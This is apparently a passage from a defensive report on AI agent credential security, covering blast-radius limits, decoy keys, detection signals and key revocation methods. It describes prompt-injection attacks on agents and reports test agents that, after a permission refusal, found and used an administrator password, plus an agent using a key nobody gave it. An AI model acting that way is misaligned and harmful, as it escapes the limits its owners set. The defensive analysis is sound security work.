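*D* is the depth of the smallest part of the organization that contains both resources, where the whole company has depth 0. *F* is a factor from 1 to 2 that rises with the sensitivity of the resources. Two resources in the same department (*D* = 1) have a distance of 0.125 to 0.25. Two that have only the company in common (*D* = 0) have a distance of 0.5 to 1. The owner picks a threshold and keeps the arrows whose largest distance is at least that high.

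In the purchasing company, the price-comparison sub-agent sends its results to the purchasing agent. If the price database belongs to the purchasing department and the payment account to the finance department, the distance is at least 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 would keep the arrow. Parisel would then count the payments among the things the sub-agent can affect, even though the sub-agent has no payment key. This deliberately overstates the danger, because an arrow doesn't prove that the sub-agent can cause a payment. But the owner can use the arrow to decide where to put a check, such as comparing each recipient's bank account with the one on record.

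Harm that passes between agents can also continue after the exposure ends. In a smart-home test in *Airlock* (2026), one agent supplied a device schedule once, at startup, and a bad entry got into another agent's memory. Stopping the first agent doesn't remove that entry.

### What *Bounded Agents* proves

Muruaga defines blast radius for a chain in which a person delegates to an agent and that agent delegates to sub-agents. Each resource has a score from 0 to 1. Each agent has a ceiling and a running total of the score that the chain has already used. An agent's maximal blast radius is the set of resources *r* that are within its scope and satisfy

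score(*r*) ≤ ceiling − amount used

Muruaga suggests a score of 0.4 × the number of people and systems affected (scaled from 0 to 1) + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity. The example scores are 0.14 for a calendar entry, 0.40 for a shared team document, 0.72 for a customer's personal record, 0.78 for sending an email outside the company, and 0.88 for a production database.

Suppose the purchasing agent's scope includes all five resources, its ceiling is 1.0, and it has used 0.14. The remaining 0.86 lets it reach everything except the production database. Muruaga's default gives a sub-agent 70% of its parent's ceiling, or 0.70. The sub-agent also inherits the 0.14 already used, leaving 0.56. Even if its scope includes all five, it can reach only the calendar entry and the team document.

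The monotonicity theorem holds that an agent can never reach a resource that the agent above it in the chain couldn't reach. The proof has three steps:

1. The sub-agent's scope contains only resources that are also in its parent's scope.
2. Its ceiling is no higher than its parent's, and its running total starts no lower, so it has no more left to use.
3. Any resource that it can afford is therefore one that its parent can also afford. The same argument applies to each further delegation.

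The proof assumes that systems outside the agents narrow the scopes, keep the running totals and use the same scores throughout the chain. Muruaga acknowledges that nobody has checked the proof by machine, but it is short enough to follow by hand.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that a sub-agent has a smaller blast radius than its parent, since a sub-agent with the same scope and ceiling can reach just as much. It also compares each agent only with those above it, so it doesn't limit what two sub-agents can do together. And it applies only to requests that pass through Muruaga's gateway. If a thief copies the payment key and contacts the payment service directly, only the service's own limits apply.

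Muruaga tested the delegation rules on 99 chains with two to eight delegations. The system allowed all 23 valid requests and refused all 76 invalid ones. These tests show that the system follows its rules, but they don't measure how much damage the rules prevent.

The attack tests show more about the system's limits. In InjecAgent, a public set of 1,054 prompt-injection cases, the system blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. When Muruaga removed one prohibited combination from the list, 39.9% of those attempts succeeded. Of the 510 attacks meant to do direct harm, 60.4% succeeded even with the complete list, because they needed only one action that the agent was allowed to take. The false invoice for $480 is an attack of this kind.

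In AgentDojo's banking tests, the rules on combinations stopped every injected payment. But a purchasing agent has to read invoices from strangers and then pay them, so its owner would probably have to exempt that combination from the rules and would lose the protection.

An attack that read data in one session and sent it out in another also succeeded, because the system doesn't remember earlier sessions. All the public tests use artificial tasks and count successful attacks without measuring how much a company would lose.

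### What nobody has measured

No published study seems to have compared the losses from the same thefts against the same agents with a shared key and with separate keys. Such a study would also need to vary where the owner keeps the keys and how soon the owner revokes them, since either can cancel the benefit of separation.

Incident reports can't replace that comparison. Ganesan examines five incidents and lists overly broad, long-lived credentials as one of four kinds of failure. But Ganesan chose the incidents to illustrate different failures, so they don't show how often broad access makes a theft worse. Companies also have little reason to publish an incident in which separate keys worked and the thief got almost nothing.

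The closest thing to a controlled test looked at mistakes by agents, not theft. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) gave agents a database login with limited rights and planted an administrator's name and password in one of the tables. In the main set of 4,032 trials, agents looked in that table in 384, the password appeared in their results in 106, and they used it in 24. All 24 cases involved two small models, Qwen3.5-9B (20) and Gemma-4-12B (4).

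Eighteen of the 24 came from a task that required a change the agent's login wasn't allowed to make. When the database rejected the change, the agent searched the tables, found the password and made the change as administrator. In another task, no agent found the password, but in 127 of 288 trials the agent tried to log in with a username it had guessed, such as "admin" or "root".

The databases enforced the limited login's restrictions correctly every time, but the login failed to contain these agents because it let them read a more powerful credential. The purchasing company can check for this flaw in advance by searching everything its agent's credentials can read for passwords, keys and tokens.

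## Detecting a compromised key and deciding to revoke it

When a stolen key gives access to data or to other keys, no spending cap limits the loss, which depends mainly on how soon the owner notices the theft. In a case Microsoft disclosed in November 2026, an attacker's AI agent searched public code on GitHub and found a client secret, the password an application uses to log in to Microsoft's cloud. Five minutes after the search began, the agent was pulling data from the victim's Azure Key Vault, a store for keys and passwords. *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, a GitGuardian article on Help Net Security, adds that when a batch of the agent's requests failed, the agent corrected them without human help and succeeded about 28 seconds later.

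Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) points out that the five minutes describe one case, not an average. They are counted from the start of the search, not from the leak, so the owner had some extra time to find the secret first. Once the search had begun, an employee who took ten minutes to open an alert would have been too late.

GitGuardian connects the case to ARTEX, an open-source security testing program that uses AI agents and that attackers have adopted. According to Cybersecurity360's *Artex*, Microsoft attributed the case only to agentic software in general.

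Amazon observed a longer campaign that did use ARTEX. On the AWS Security Blog, Moses reports that Amazon's decoy servers captured requests from attackers' agents from October 3 to November 5, 2026, and that these requests contained the agents' own records of their campaigns. According to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, the agents took API keys for AI models from exposed applications, checked that the keys worked, and pooled them to pay for the models that searched for more keys. The records named hundreds of targets, though Amazon cautions that the attackers did not necessarily breach all of them. The operators also had their agents grade each stolen credential by what it gave access to.

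Owners have often been much slower. Black Engineer's *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* describes an intrusion that began with an unused cloud key and reached about ten cloud accounts in 44 hours before anyone detected it. WorkOS, a developer platform company, admitted that it was late to detect a breach by a researcher's runaway ARTEX agent, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026).

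### Leak scanning

Owners have the most time to respond if they find a leaked key before an attacker does. GitHub automatically scans public repositories for free, including old versions, side branches, comments and discussions, and sends an alert when it finds a credential. Infobae stresses that the owner must then invalidate the credential, because deleting it from the code isn't enough.

GitGuardian tested how easily an agent finds credentials that a developer has deleted. Its researchers put nine credentials in a simulated repository, some of them only in old versions or side branches, and gave an ARTEX agent no special tool for finding secrets. In every run where the agent investigated, it found eight of the nine, including a key that the developer had removed in the next change after adding it. The model declined to use the keys, so the test shows only that it could find them.

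A scanner can miss a key in a format it doesn't recognize or in a place it doesn't search. Wiz looked at 50 AI companies in 2025 and found that 65% had leaked working secrets on GitHub, many of them in deleted copies of projects or in employees' personal repositories. ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets* reports that half of Wiz's warnings got no answer or never arrived. A scanner also finds nothing if the thief never publishes the key. It wouldn't have caught the theft at METR, where the attacker asked an agent for its key.

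### Use from an unexpected place or for an unexpected purpose

Every verifier can record where a request comes from. If the purchasing agent's database key sits with a broker at one fixed address, a request from anywhere else is suspicious, and the database might as well refuse it. This check is harder to apply to an agent that moves between cloud machines, because its address changes for innocent reasons. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports Microsoft's finding that attackers who use ARTEX vary their source addresses to get past simple blocks. Checking addresses also doesn't detect a hijacked agent, because its requests still come from the expected address.

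The content of the requests is often a better signal. Entro Security's *LLMjacking in the Wild* found that thieves first used stolen cloud keys to check which services and permissions the keys gave them. The purchasing agent never needs to check this to look up a price. Entro also saw programs' keys suddenly being used from a web browser.

Attackers' agents are currently noisy, sending bursts of varied requests and retrying quickly. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre says such tools "trade stealth for speed", but warns that later ones may be quieter.

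A thief who uses a key for its normal purpose is hard to spot. Red Sky Alliance notes that a request to an AI model with a stolen but valid credential looks the same to the service as a legitimate one. The volume of requests may still reveal the theft, though it didn't at METR. The false invoice for $480 wouldn't stand out either.

### Why single-purpose keys give clearer signals

A key with many uses produces many odd-looking requests that turn out to be harmless. Suppose the chance that a given key is in a thief's hands on any one day is 1 in 1,000, and that a thief makes an unusual request on half of those days. The remaining assumption is how often the key's rightful holder makes one:

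| Key | Unusual requests when nobody has stolen the key | Chance of theft, given an unusual request |
|---|---|---|
| One key for mail, database, payments and model | On 5% of days | About 1% |
| Key for price lookups only | On 0.1% of days | About 33% |

For the shared key, the chance that an alarm signals a real theft is 0.001 × 0.5 divided by (0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.05), or about 1%. The security team would have to investigate about a hundred alarms to find one theft, and would probably stop reading them. For the price key, one alarm in three is real. These figures are invented, but the effect is general, because legitimate use of a key is less likely to look unusual when the key has a narrower purpose.

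The owner can often turn a key's purpose into a fixed rule. If the payment service's public records list the payment key only for signing orders, any login attempt with that key is wrong, and nobody has to estimate what normal use is.

### Signature counters

A signature counter can reveal that two copies of a key exist. The Web Authentication standard includes one for passkeys, and the purchasing company could use the same method for its payment key:

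1. The keystore adds one to a counter each time it signs, and includes the number in the signed message.
2. The payment service remembers the highest number it has seen, which is now 412.
3. A thief who has copied the key and the counter signs an order with the number 413, and the service accepts it.
4. The agent's own counter still stands at 412, so its next order also has the number 413. The service sees that the number hasn't risen and raises an alarm.

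A signature counter reveals a copied key only when the agent next signs something, so a thief who uses the copy on Friday evening may go undetected until Monday. The counter also can't show which copy is the thief's. Two legitimate requests that arrive out of order cause a false alarm, and the check is useless on devices that always report zero. It also can't detect misuse of a key that is still in its rightful keystore, because the keystore makes every signature and the counter rises normally.

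### Decoy keys

A decoy key, also called a canary credential, grants no access, and no legitimate process should use it. The owner leaves it where a thief might look and gets an alert when someone tries it.

Attackers do take decoy keys. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes six cloud machines that took 53 decoy Amazon credentials from a network of decoy servers in six days. The machines tried to use the keys on an AI model within ten seconds of each theft. Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* reports on an Amazon study from December 2026, in which an intruder on a decoy MCP server took 348 milliseconds to pick out the tool that handed out fake cloud credentials and tested them within ten seconds. Amazon believes with moderate confidence that the intruder was an autonomous agent.

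The median time between Amazon switching on a new decoy and the first attack on AI software also fell, from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026, according to Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026).

These observations include only attackers who touched a decoy, so they can't show how many ignored the decoys. A thief who finds a real key first may have no reason to look further, and a hijacked agent that uses its own keys has no need to try a decoy.

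### A test of decoys on AI agents

*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested decoys against agents in an artificial system where the attacker's goal was to export a set of records. A forgotten debugging page leaked the real key. The agents ran on two small models, with 4 billion and 9.7 billion parameters.

In an exploratory test, Ghifiardi placed decoys beside the leaking page. The larger model ignored them in both sessions that had decoys, read the real key, and exported the records in six requests. Ghifiardi then moved the decoy to the page where the real key had been and ran 60 sessions with the smaller model:

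| What the debugging page contained | Sessions in which the agent exported the records | Sessions in which the system cut off the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Nothing (the page was gone) | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| A decoy key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the leak therefore accounted for all the measurable prevention. The decoy added detection, which is still valuable because it identified an attacker who might have gone on to try something else. With only 20 sessions per condition, the true success rate against either defense could be as high as 16%.

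Ghifiardi also ran groups of agents against the system on November 14, 2026. In one run with the larger model, three of the five attacking agents used the decoy key. The system cut them off 39, 54 and 59 seconds after giving them the key and refused their 58 later requests, while the other agents kept their access. Those times mostly measure how long the agents took to try the key, because the system reacted to its first use. The real attackers that hrbrmstr observed took ten seconds to do so.

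No agent exported any records in that run, but the defense was not the only reason. All 90 export requests went to an address that didn't exist, and the test software blocked 19 of one agent's 40 requests. In another run, six agents shared one computer and ran out of time before any of them used the decoy.

The run with the smaller model produced a false alarm. A legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it fetched the debugging page, used the key it found there instead, and lost its access. Agents on ordinary tasks did something similar in the database trials, where they found an administrator's password and used it. The usual argument for decoys is that honest users have no reason to touch them. That argument is weaker when the honest user is an agent that picks up whatever looks useful. The owner would probably still want to know that an agent uses keys nobody gave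 it, but shouldn't conclude that an attacker has gained access.

Once the purchasing company has moved its agent's real keys to a broker and a keystore, the environment file that used to hold them is a good place for a decoy, because malware would look there first. The company should also test whether its own agent tries to use the decoy.

### A rule for deciding

None of these signals proves a theft, so the company needs a rule for acting on a suspicion. It should revoke the key when

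*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

where *p* is the probability that the key is compromised, *D* is the damage that revoking it would avoid, and *C* is the cost of the outage if the alarm is false.

Suppose the payment key signs an order at an odd hour, and the security team estimates a 10% chance that the key is compromised. If it is, revoking it would save the next day's allowance of $5,000. If the alarm is false, revoking it would cost $300 in late payments and staff time. The expected saving is 10% of $5,000, or $500, and the expected cost is 90% of $300, or $270, so the company should revoke the key.

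Few teams can tell a 10% suspicion from a 7% one. A team can instead work out the break-even probability, *C* / (*C* + *D*), in advance and ask only whether its suspicion is clearly above or below that.

| Key | Damage avoided | Cost of the outage | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment key | $5,000 | $300 | 5.7% |
| One key for payments and the model, with model spending capped at $100 a day | $5,100 | $1,500 | 22.7% |
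| One of five payment keys, each for a fifth of the suppliers | $1,000 | $60 | 5.7% |

With the shared key, a false alarm stops all of the agent's work, so at 10% the company would have to leave a possibly stolen key in use. Splitting the payment key into five equal parts doesn't change the break-even point, because it reduces the damage and the outage by the same proportion. But it cuts the cost of a false alarm from $300 to $60, so the team will hesitate less to revoke a key.

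The damage avoided excludes anything a thief has already taken, but it includes harm done through any further access the key leads to. Sysdig, a cloud security company, describes an intruder who started with test credentials from public storage and moved through 19 identities in the victim's Amazon account. An owner who estimated *D* only from the test data those credentials opened would have set it far too low.

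When a key appears in public, the company can skip the calculation. The decoys suggest that someone will try the key within minutes or seconds, so *p* is close to 1.

Microsoft's 2026 repository compromise shows the harm that can come both from leaving stolen secrets in place and from disabling something others rely on. Outside researchers believe that attackers used stolen Microsoft secrets in mid-May, that Microsoft didn't replace them, and that the same attackers used them again about a month later to compromise 73 repositories. GitHub then disabled those repositories, and every automated job elsewhere that relied on one popular component stopped working, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them*. When outsiders depend on a credential or component, *C* has to include their losses.

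### Suspension

Suspending a credential makes verifiers refuse it temporarily without permanently revoking it. If the alarm is false, the owner lifts the suspension and the old key works again, so nobody has to create and distribute a new one. What Ghifiardi calls revocation was a suspension, because it lasted 15 minutes.

Suspending a key costs less than revoking it, so a weaker suspicion can justify a suspension. Suppose suspending the payment key for an hour costs $20, and a thief could otherwise take the day's $5,000 in that hour. Suspending the key is then worthwhile if the probability of theft is above about 0.4%. During the hour, someone can phone the supplier or read the log, and then either lift the suspension or revoke the key.

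A thief can wait out a 15-minute suspension and then use the stolen key again. The payment key should therefore stay suspended until a person lifts the suspension. The suspension of the price-lookup key could end automatically, since a long outage may do more harm than a few leaked prices, provided the system suspends the key again at the next alarm.

A suspension also has to cover the service the thief wants. In 2024, the security firm Permiso deliberately leaked an Amazon key on GitHub. SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* reports that Amazon noticed the leak the same day and restricted the key on August 1. The heaviest abuse, more than 75,000 prompts to AI models in two days, came about 40 days after the leak. If Permiso leaked the key when the experiment began on June 25, this abuse came a few days after the restriction, which apparently left the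 AI service open. Amazon replied that the test had deliberately ignored good security practice. Amazon may have changed the restriction since.

### Automatic and human decisions

Software can reliably read an alert, judge it and act within five minutes at night, but a person can't. In Ghifiardi's test on Google's cloud, an attacker with a valid token logged in to a decoy server, and the system refused the attacker's next export request within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login. A legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. An earlier version took 266 milliseconds. These are two measurements on a small test system with no other traffic, but even a delay a hundred times longer would be well under a minute.

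The decision rule suggests where to use automation. Software can suspend one agent's payment key on moderate suspicion, because a mistake does little harm and one person can reverse it. Revoking the issuing key causes a far larger outage, so people should make that decision, and the company has to keep them on call.

Automatic suspension is open to the same sabotage as automatic revocation. If ten failed logins suspend a key, anyone who knows the agent's name can stop the agent by failing ten times. The company should instead use triggers that an outsider can't set off. A request that falls outside the key's purpose, or whose counter hasn't risen, should count only if its signature is valid. Anyone who can send such a request either has the key or controls the agent, and either way the key should be suspended.

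The alerts need protection too. Ghifiardi's system accepted them only from the decoy server's verified address, and it required a signature on each resulting order to suspend a client. It rejected forged orders, repeated orders and orders delayed by more than 30 seconds. It also ignored any address that a client claimed for itself, so an attacker couldn't pose as another client to get that client suspended. Ghifiardi concedes that blocking a network address can cut off innocent clients that share it, which is a reason to suspend the credential instead.

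An attacker can still use prompt injection to make a legitimate agent try a decoy key. A supplier's email might tell the purchasing agent to try the old key in the environment file, and the system would suspend the agent. The first suspension is reasonable, since the agent did follow a stranger's instructions. But the attacker can send the same email every morning, and the system will suspend the agent again after each restart until someone removes the email.

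If the company runs many agents, one such email could stop them all. The company could limit this by having the software call a person after three automatic suspensions in an hour, before it suspends anything else. An attacker who knows the limit might trigger three false alarms first and then steal from a fourth agent. The limit should therefore not apply to keys that can move money or create credentials, even though this means an attacker may sometimes be able to delay the company's payments.

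## Ways to revoke a key and how long each takes

After the purchasing company decides to revoke a credential, an attacker can keep using it until the verifiers find out. The revocation delay is the time from that decision until the last verifier refuses the credential. API Evangelist (2026), a commentary site on software interfaces, points out that nobody can undo the signature on a token already in circulation. The company can only get newer information to the verifiers or wait for the token to expire.

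### Deleting a key or asking the issuer

An administrator revokes an API key by deleting its record at the service, which makes the next lookup fail. This can take less than a second. But large services often keep copies of their records on many servers, and a server that updates its copy every ten minutes may accept a deleted key for up to ten more minutes. A server that loses contact with the main records has to rely on its old copy or refuse every key.

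Tokens can work in a similar way. Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, describe tokens that are only reference numbers, while the permissions stay in the issuer's records. The OAuth standard for looking them up is RFC 7662, or token introspection:

1. The agent sends its token to the supplier database.
2. The database forwards the token to the issuer.
3. The issuer looks it up and replies that it is active or inactive.
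4. The database carries out the request only if the token is active.

If the database asks the issuer on every request whether the token is still valid, the revocation delay is close to zero. If it reuses each answer for a minute to save time, the delay can be a minute. Asking every time adds a query to every request, so a thief who sends 100 requests a second causes 100 queries a second at the issuer. If the issuer is unreachable, the database can't check whether any token is still valid.

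Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, accept this drawback in most cases because networks are nearly always available. They think a token is extremely hard or even impossible to revoke if the verifier checks it entirely offline.

### Expiry

A short-lived token expires without any message to the verifiers, because each verifier checks the token's expiry time against its own clock. A thief who copies a five-minute token at a random moment can use it for 2.5 minutes on average. With a one-hour token, the average is 30 minutes. A thief who stays on the agent's machine can use each token for longer by copying it as soon as the agent receives it.

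These figures hold only if the thief can't renew the token. Suppose the thief has also copied the agent's refresh token. The company learns of the theft at 10:00, but its issuer keeps accepting renewals until 10:10. The thief renews at the last second and has access until 10:15. The longest revocation delay is therefore

time to cut off renewal + lifetime of the token

or 15 minutes in this case. Revoking the access token at 10:00 wouldn't have helped, because the thief would have asked for another. The company has to cut off renewal first, which for the purchasing agent means that the issuer must refuse both the refresh token and the identity key.

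Shorter token lifetimes require more renewals. With five-minute tokens, 1,000 agents send the issuer about three renewal requests a second, compared with one every few seconds for one-hour tokens. If the issuer fails, every agent using five-minute tokens loses access within five minutes.

Prakash prefers using tokens that expire in less than an hour over having a system to revoke them, but includes a revocation list as an option for high-security uses. Subramanian and Sengupta suggest a five-minute lifetime as one possibility. A fast thief could copy the whole supplier database within either lifetime.

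### What an OAuth revocation request achieves

OAuth has had a standard way to revoke tokens since 2013. Lodderstedt and colleagues wrote it mainly for people who log out or uninstall an app, and they say that in general it isn't intended as a countermeasure to token theft. A request has four steps:

1. The agent's software sends the token to the issuer, along with its own login credentials.
2. The issuer checks those credentials and confirms that it issued the token to this agent.
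3. The issuer invalidates the token. If it is a refresh token, the issuer should also invalidate the access tokens that came from the same grant, provided it supports this.
4. The issuer replies with code 200, which means success.

The standard requires issuers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. If an issuer doesn't support revoking access tokens, a thief's current access token works until it expires. If it does, the revocation may still reach some servers later than others.

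The issuer returns 200 both when it revokes a token and when it receives an invalid one, so a 200 reply doesn't prove that the request revoked anything. If someone on the security team pastes only half of the stolen token into the request, the issuer still returns 200. A 503 reply means that the issuer is unavailable, and the company must assume that the token still works.

The standard also gives the security team no way to revoke a token the team has never seen, such as one the thief obtained with the identity key. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a request that names a user instead of a token. A company's login system or a security tool sends the request to an issuer, which must then revoke all of that user's refresh tokens and require a new login before issuing more. The proposal again only recommends that the issuer invalidate the access tokens, since this may not be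 technically feasible.

The issuer replies with code 204 once it has started revoking the tokens, and some may still work at that point. It can optionally send a separate notice when it has finished.

Forcing a new login usually stops a thief who has stolen a person's token, because the thief can't log in as that person. But if an agent logs in with an identity key, a thief who has copied that key can log in again immediately, so the issuer has to refuse the key too.

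Parecki's proposal is a draft submitted by an individual to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards. The February 2026 revision was due to expire on August 29 unless a newer one replaced it. A company's issuers may not support this kind of request.

### Published lists

The purchasing agent's identity key comes with a certificate. Issuers have long revoked certificates by publishing their serial numbers in a certificate revocation list (CRL). The issuer signs the list and states when the next one is due. Verifiers download the list and refuse any certificate on it.

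If the issuer publishes a list of revoked certificates once a day, a verifier may accept a stolen certificate for up to 24 hours. The issuer can publish an emergency list sooner, but a verifier whose copy has not expired may not look for a new one. An attacker who blocks the download can also keep the old list in use until it expires.

With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the verifier requests the status of a single certificate and receives a signed response with its own expiry date. This avoids downloading a long list of revoked certificates, but a verifier that reuses a response until it expires can miss a revocation in the meantime.

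A status list is a more compact design for tokens and other digital credentials:

1. The issuer gives each token a position in a list and writes that position into the token.
2. The list contains one bit for each token, 0 for valid and 1 for revoked. The issuer compresses and signs it.
3. The verifier downloads the list and keeps it for a limited time.
4. When an agent presents a token, the verifier checks the bit at its position.

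A list for a million tokens takes 125 kilobytes before compression. One download covers all of them, and the issuer doesn't learn which token an agent is using. The revocation delay depends on how often the issuer updates the list and how long verifiers keep their copies. If the issuer publishes every minute and verifiers keep each copy for five minutes, the delay can be about six minutes.

The IETF has approved *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) as a standard for such lists, and its editors were preparing the June 2026 revision for publication. W3C published a similar standard for digital credentials, the Bitstring Status List, in 2025.

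Another option is a cryptographic accumulator, a short value that represents the whole set of valid credentials. Each agent carries a proof that its credential is in the set, and the proof fails once the issuer removes the credential and the verifier has the new value. Subramanian and Sengupta say the cryptography is complex to manage.

Measured delays for any of these lists are hard to find. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026), which proposes a competing method, estimates hours to days for CRLs and OCSP, and 15–60 minutes for token introspection. The introspection figure is the lifetime of a typical access token, but a verifier that checked with the issuer every time would refuse a revoked token immediately. For W3C's status list, the paper estimates seconds to minutes in one table and up to an hour in another.

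### Cutoff times

A revocation list can only include tokens that the issuer can identify, while a cutoff time also covers the others. Signed tokens usually include their creation time, so the company can tell every verifier to refuse any of the purchasing agent's tokens created before, say, 10:10. Each verifier needs to store only one time per agent, and can delete it once all the old tokens have expired.

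The company again has to stop renewals first, or the thief can get a new token at 10:11 that passes the check. If the issuer's clock is a minute fast, a token issued at 10:09:30 is stamped 10:10:30 and also passes. The company can avoid this by setting the cutoff a few minutes after it stops renewals and issuing no new tokens until the cutoff has passed.

The revocation delay is the time it takes for the cutoff time to reach the last verifier. A verifier that never receives it accepts old tokens until they expire. A cutoff also doesn't work if a thief has the issuer's signing key, because the thief can forge tokens with any creation time.

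### Pushed events

The issuer can send revocations to the verifiers instead of waiting for them to ask. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework standardizes how services exchange security events, and its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines particular events, such as the end of a session. For the purchasing agent, the exchange might go as follows:

1. The supplier database registers with the company's issuer to receive events about agents.
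2. When the company revokes the agent's access, the issuer signs an event that names the agent and sends it to the database.
3. The database checks the signature, ends the agent's session and refuses its older tokens.
4. The database confirms receipt. If it doesn't, the issuer sends the event again.

South describes delivery as nearly real-time. The load is small because the issuer sends messages only when something happens. South also mentions OpenID Provider Commands, a newer protocol that lets a login provider instruct a service to end a particular account's session.

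This also makes a broken connection hard to notice. If the database receives no events, either the company has revoked nothing or the messages aren't getting through. The issuer can send a test event every minute so that the database can detect a failure when the tests stop. The database then needs a rule for handling tokens whose status it can no longer confirm.

South considers revocation largely unsolved when agents pass on narrowed tokens offline, because no clear mechanism reaches every later holder. South suggests shared signals to speed up revocation, and limits on use for cases where it comes late.

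### Heartbeat credentials

In Deochake's design, an agent needs regular proof that its permission still stands. A parent, such as the program that starts the purchasing agent, provides this proof by signing a short message called a heartbeat every few seconds. The company therefore doesn't have to tell verifiers that it has revoked an agent, as it usually would.

The parent divides time into numbered periods of, for example, ten seconds. In each period:

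1. It computes a fingerprint of its public heartbeat key together with the period's number.
2. It signs the fingerprint with its private heartbeat key.
3. It sends the signature and the period's number to its agents, in a message of about 168 bytes.

When an agent contacts a service, the service sends a random challenge. The agent signs the challenge together with the latest heartbeat and sends the result with its credential. The service needs only a clock and a stored copy of the parent's public heartbeat key to make four checks:

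1. The heartbeat isn't too old.
2. The parent's signature matches the period's number.
3. The agent's credential contains a fingerprint that ties it to this parent's heartbeat key.
4. The agent's own signature is valid.

If the company stops the parent, the agent's last heartbeat soon becomes too old, even if the service is completely offline. The agent can keep working for at most

*W* + Δ + ε

where *W* is the maximum age of a heartbeat, Δ is the time between heartbeats and ε is the largest difference between the parent's clock and the service's. With *W* = 30 seconds, Δ = 10 seconds and ε = 1 second, the limit is 41 seconds. The formula includes Δ because the service counts whole periods, so a heartbeat can be almost ten seconds older than it appears. With perfect clocks, an agent that has the newest heartbeat loses access after 30–40 seconds.

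In Deochake's tests, access ended after 39.2 seconds when the formula's limit was 40 seconds, and after 7.8 seconds when the limit was 8. In a test with three levels of agents, access ended after 8.16 seconds, slightly over the 8-second limit, though Deochake counts the test as passed. The four checks took about 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary computer.

Deochake also tested agents that ran on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. After the parent stopped, five agents with one-hour OAuth tokens made 175 more calls in the 44.7 seconds the test lasted. Five agents with heartbeat credentials made 48 calls over 11.9 seconds and none after that. In another test, an agent received a prompt injection with instructions to ignore authentication errors. It kept trying, but the system rejected all ten of its calls.

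When an attacker stole one agent's key and its stored heartbeat, both the attacker and the agent lost access 13.2 seconds after the company revoked the parent. Deochake calls this a 295-fold improvement over a one-hour token, but 3,600 divided by 13.2 is about 273. The paper's main claim, a 90-fold improvement, depends on the choice of a one-hour token. It compares 3,600 seconds with 40, and against a five-minute token the improvement would be 7.5-fold.

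### Where heartbeats fail

A heartbeat proves only that someone could use the parent's key. If a thief copies that key, the thief can sign heartbeats indefinitely, and the company has to reach every service to replace the public key. Deochake therefore keeps the private key in secure hardware and treats its misuse as outside the design's scope. But the period numbers are predictable, so an attacker who controls the parent's software could have the hardware sign a day's heartbeats in advance and use each one in its period, without copying the key. DPoP without nonces has the same weakness. To prevent this, the hardware would have to refuse to sign for future periods, using a clock that the attacker can't change.

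Revoking a single agent is also harder than the paper suggests. Deochake proposes that the parent stop sending heartbeats to that agent while the others continue. But all the parent's agents receive the same heartbeat, which contains nothing about its recipient, so a revoked agent can keep working if it gets a copy from another agent. A separate heartbeat key for each agent would prevent this, but the parent would then have to sign a heartbeat for every agent.

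With the settings above, a legitimate agent loses access only if it misses four heartbeats in a row. If the network loses 10% of messages at random, the chance of this is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. Deochake's simulation with 100 agents refused 0.15% of legitimate requests, probably because some agents lost their first heartbeat and had no earlier one to use. Sending each heartbeat over two independent routes reduced the refusal rate to 0.01%.

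Real networks often lose many messages at once. If the parent can't reach its agents for about 40 seconds, they all stop, which Deochake concedes is unacceptable for critical work. The parent can send heartbeats in advance, or the service can accept older ones, but either measure also lets a revoked agent keep working longer.

Access also depends on the service's clock. If it is 30 seconds slow, a revoked agent may keep its access for up to 70 seconds, and if it is 30 seconds fast, the service may refuse legitimate agents.

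### Limits on the number of uses

How much an attacker can do during any of these delays depends on the attacker's speed as well as the length of the delay. Parakhin (2026) argues in *The Bureaucracy of Speed* that a 60-second delay hardly matters for a person but can let an agent making 100 calls a second make about 6,000 unauthorized calls. At 10,000 calls a second, the number would be 600,000.

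Parakhin recommends credentials with a limited number of uses, which South also proposes. The issuer grants, say, 50 uses, and the agent must ask for more when they run out. If the company has revoked the agent's access, the issuer refuses. A thief can therefore make at most 50 calls after the revocation, no matter how quickly they make them. Parakhin derives the rule from computer processors, which keep copies of data in memory and have to stop using a copy when the original changes. A token is similarly a copy of a permission that the issuer may have since withdrawn.

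Parakhin simulated four methods in three scenarios, with ten runs of each combination. The simulation measures time in abstract steps called ticks. The table gives the average number of unauthorized calls:

| Scenario | Pushed revocation | Periodic checks | Expiry | Limited uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent makes 100 calls per tick | 500 | 2,400 | 6,000 | 50 |
| Ten slow agents pass authority down a chain | 14.9 | 35.3 | 29.9 | 32.3 |
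| Five agents speed up suddenly and trigger revocation | 108.0 | 10.8 | 2,950.8 | 16.0 |

The first row follows from the settings. The company revoked the token at the start of its 60-tick lifetime, and 100 calls per tick for 60 ticks is 6,000 calls. The result for periodic checks is less clear. Parakhin's formula adds the network delay to the 23 ticks between checks, but it uses a delay of one tick, which gives 2,400 calls. The stated setting is five ticks, which would give 2,800.

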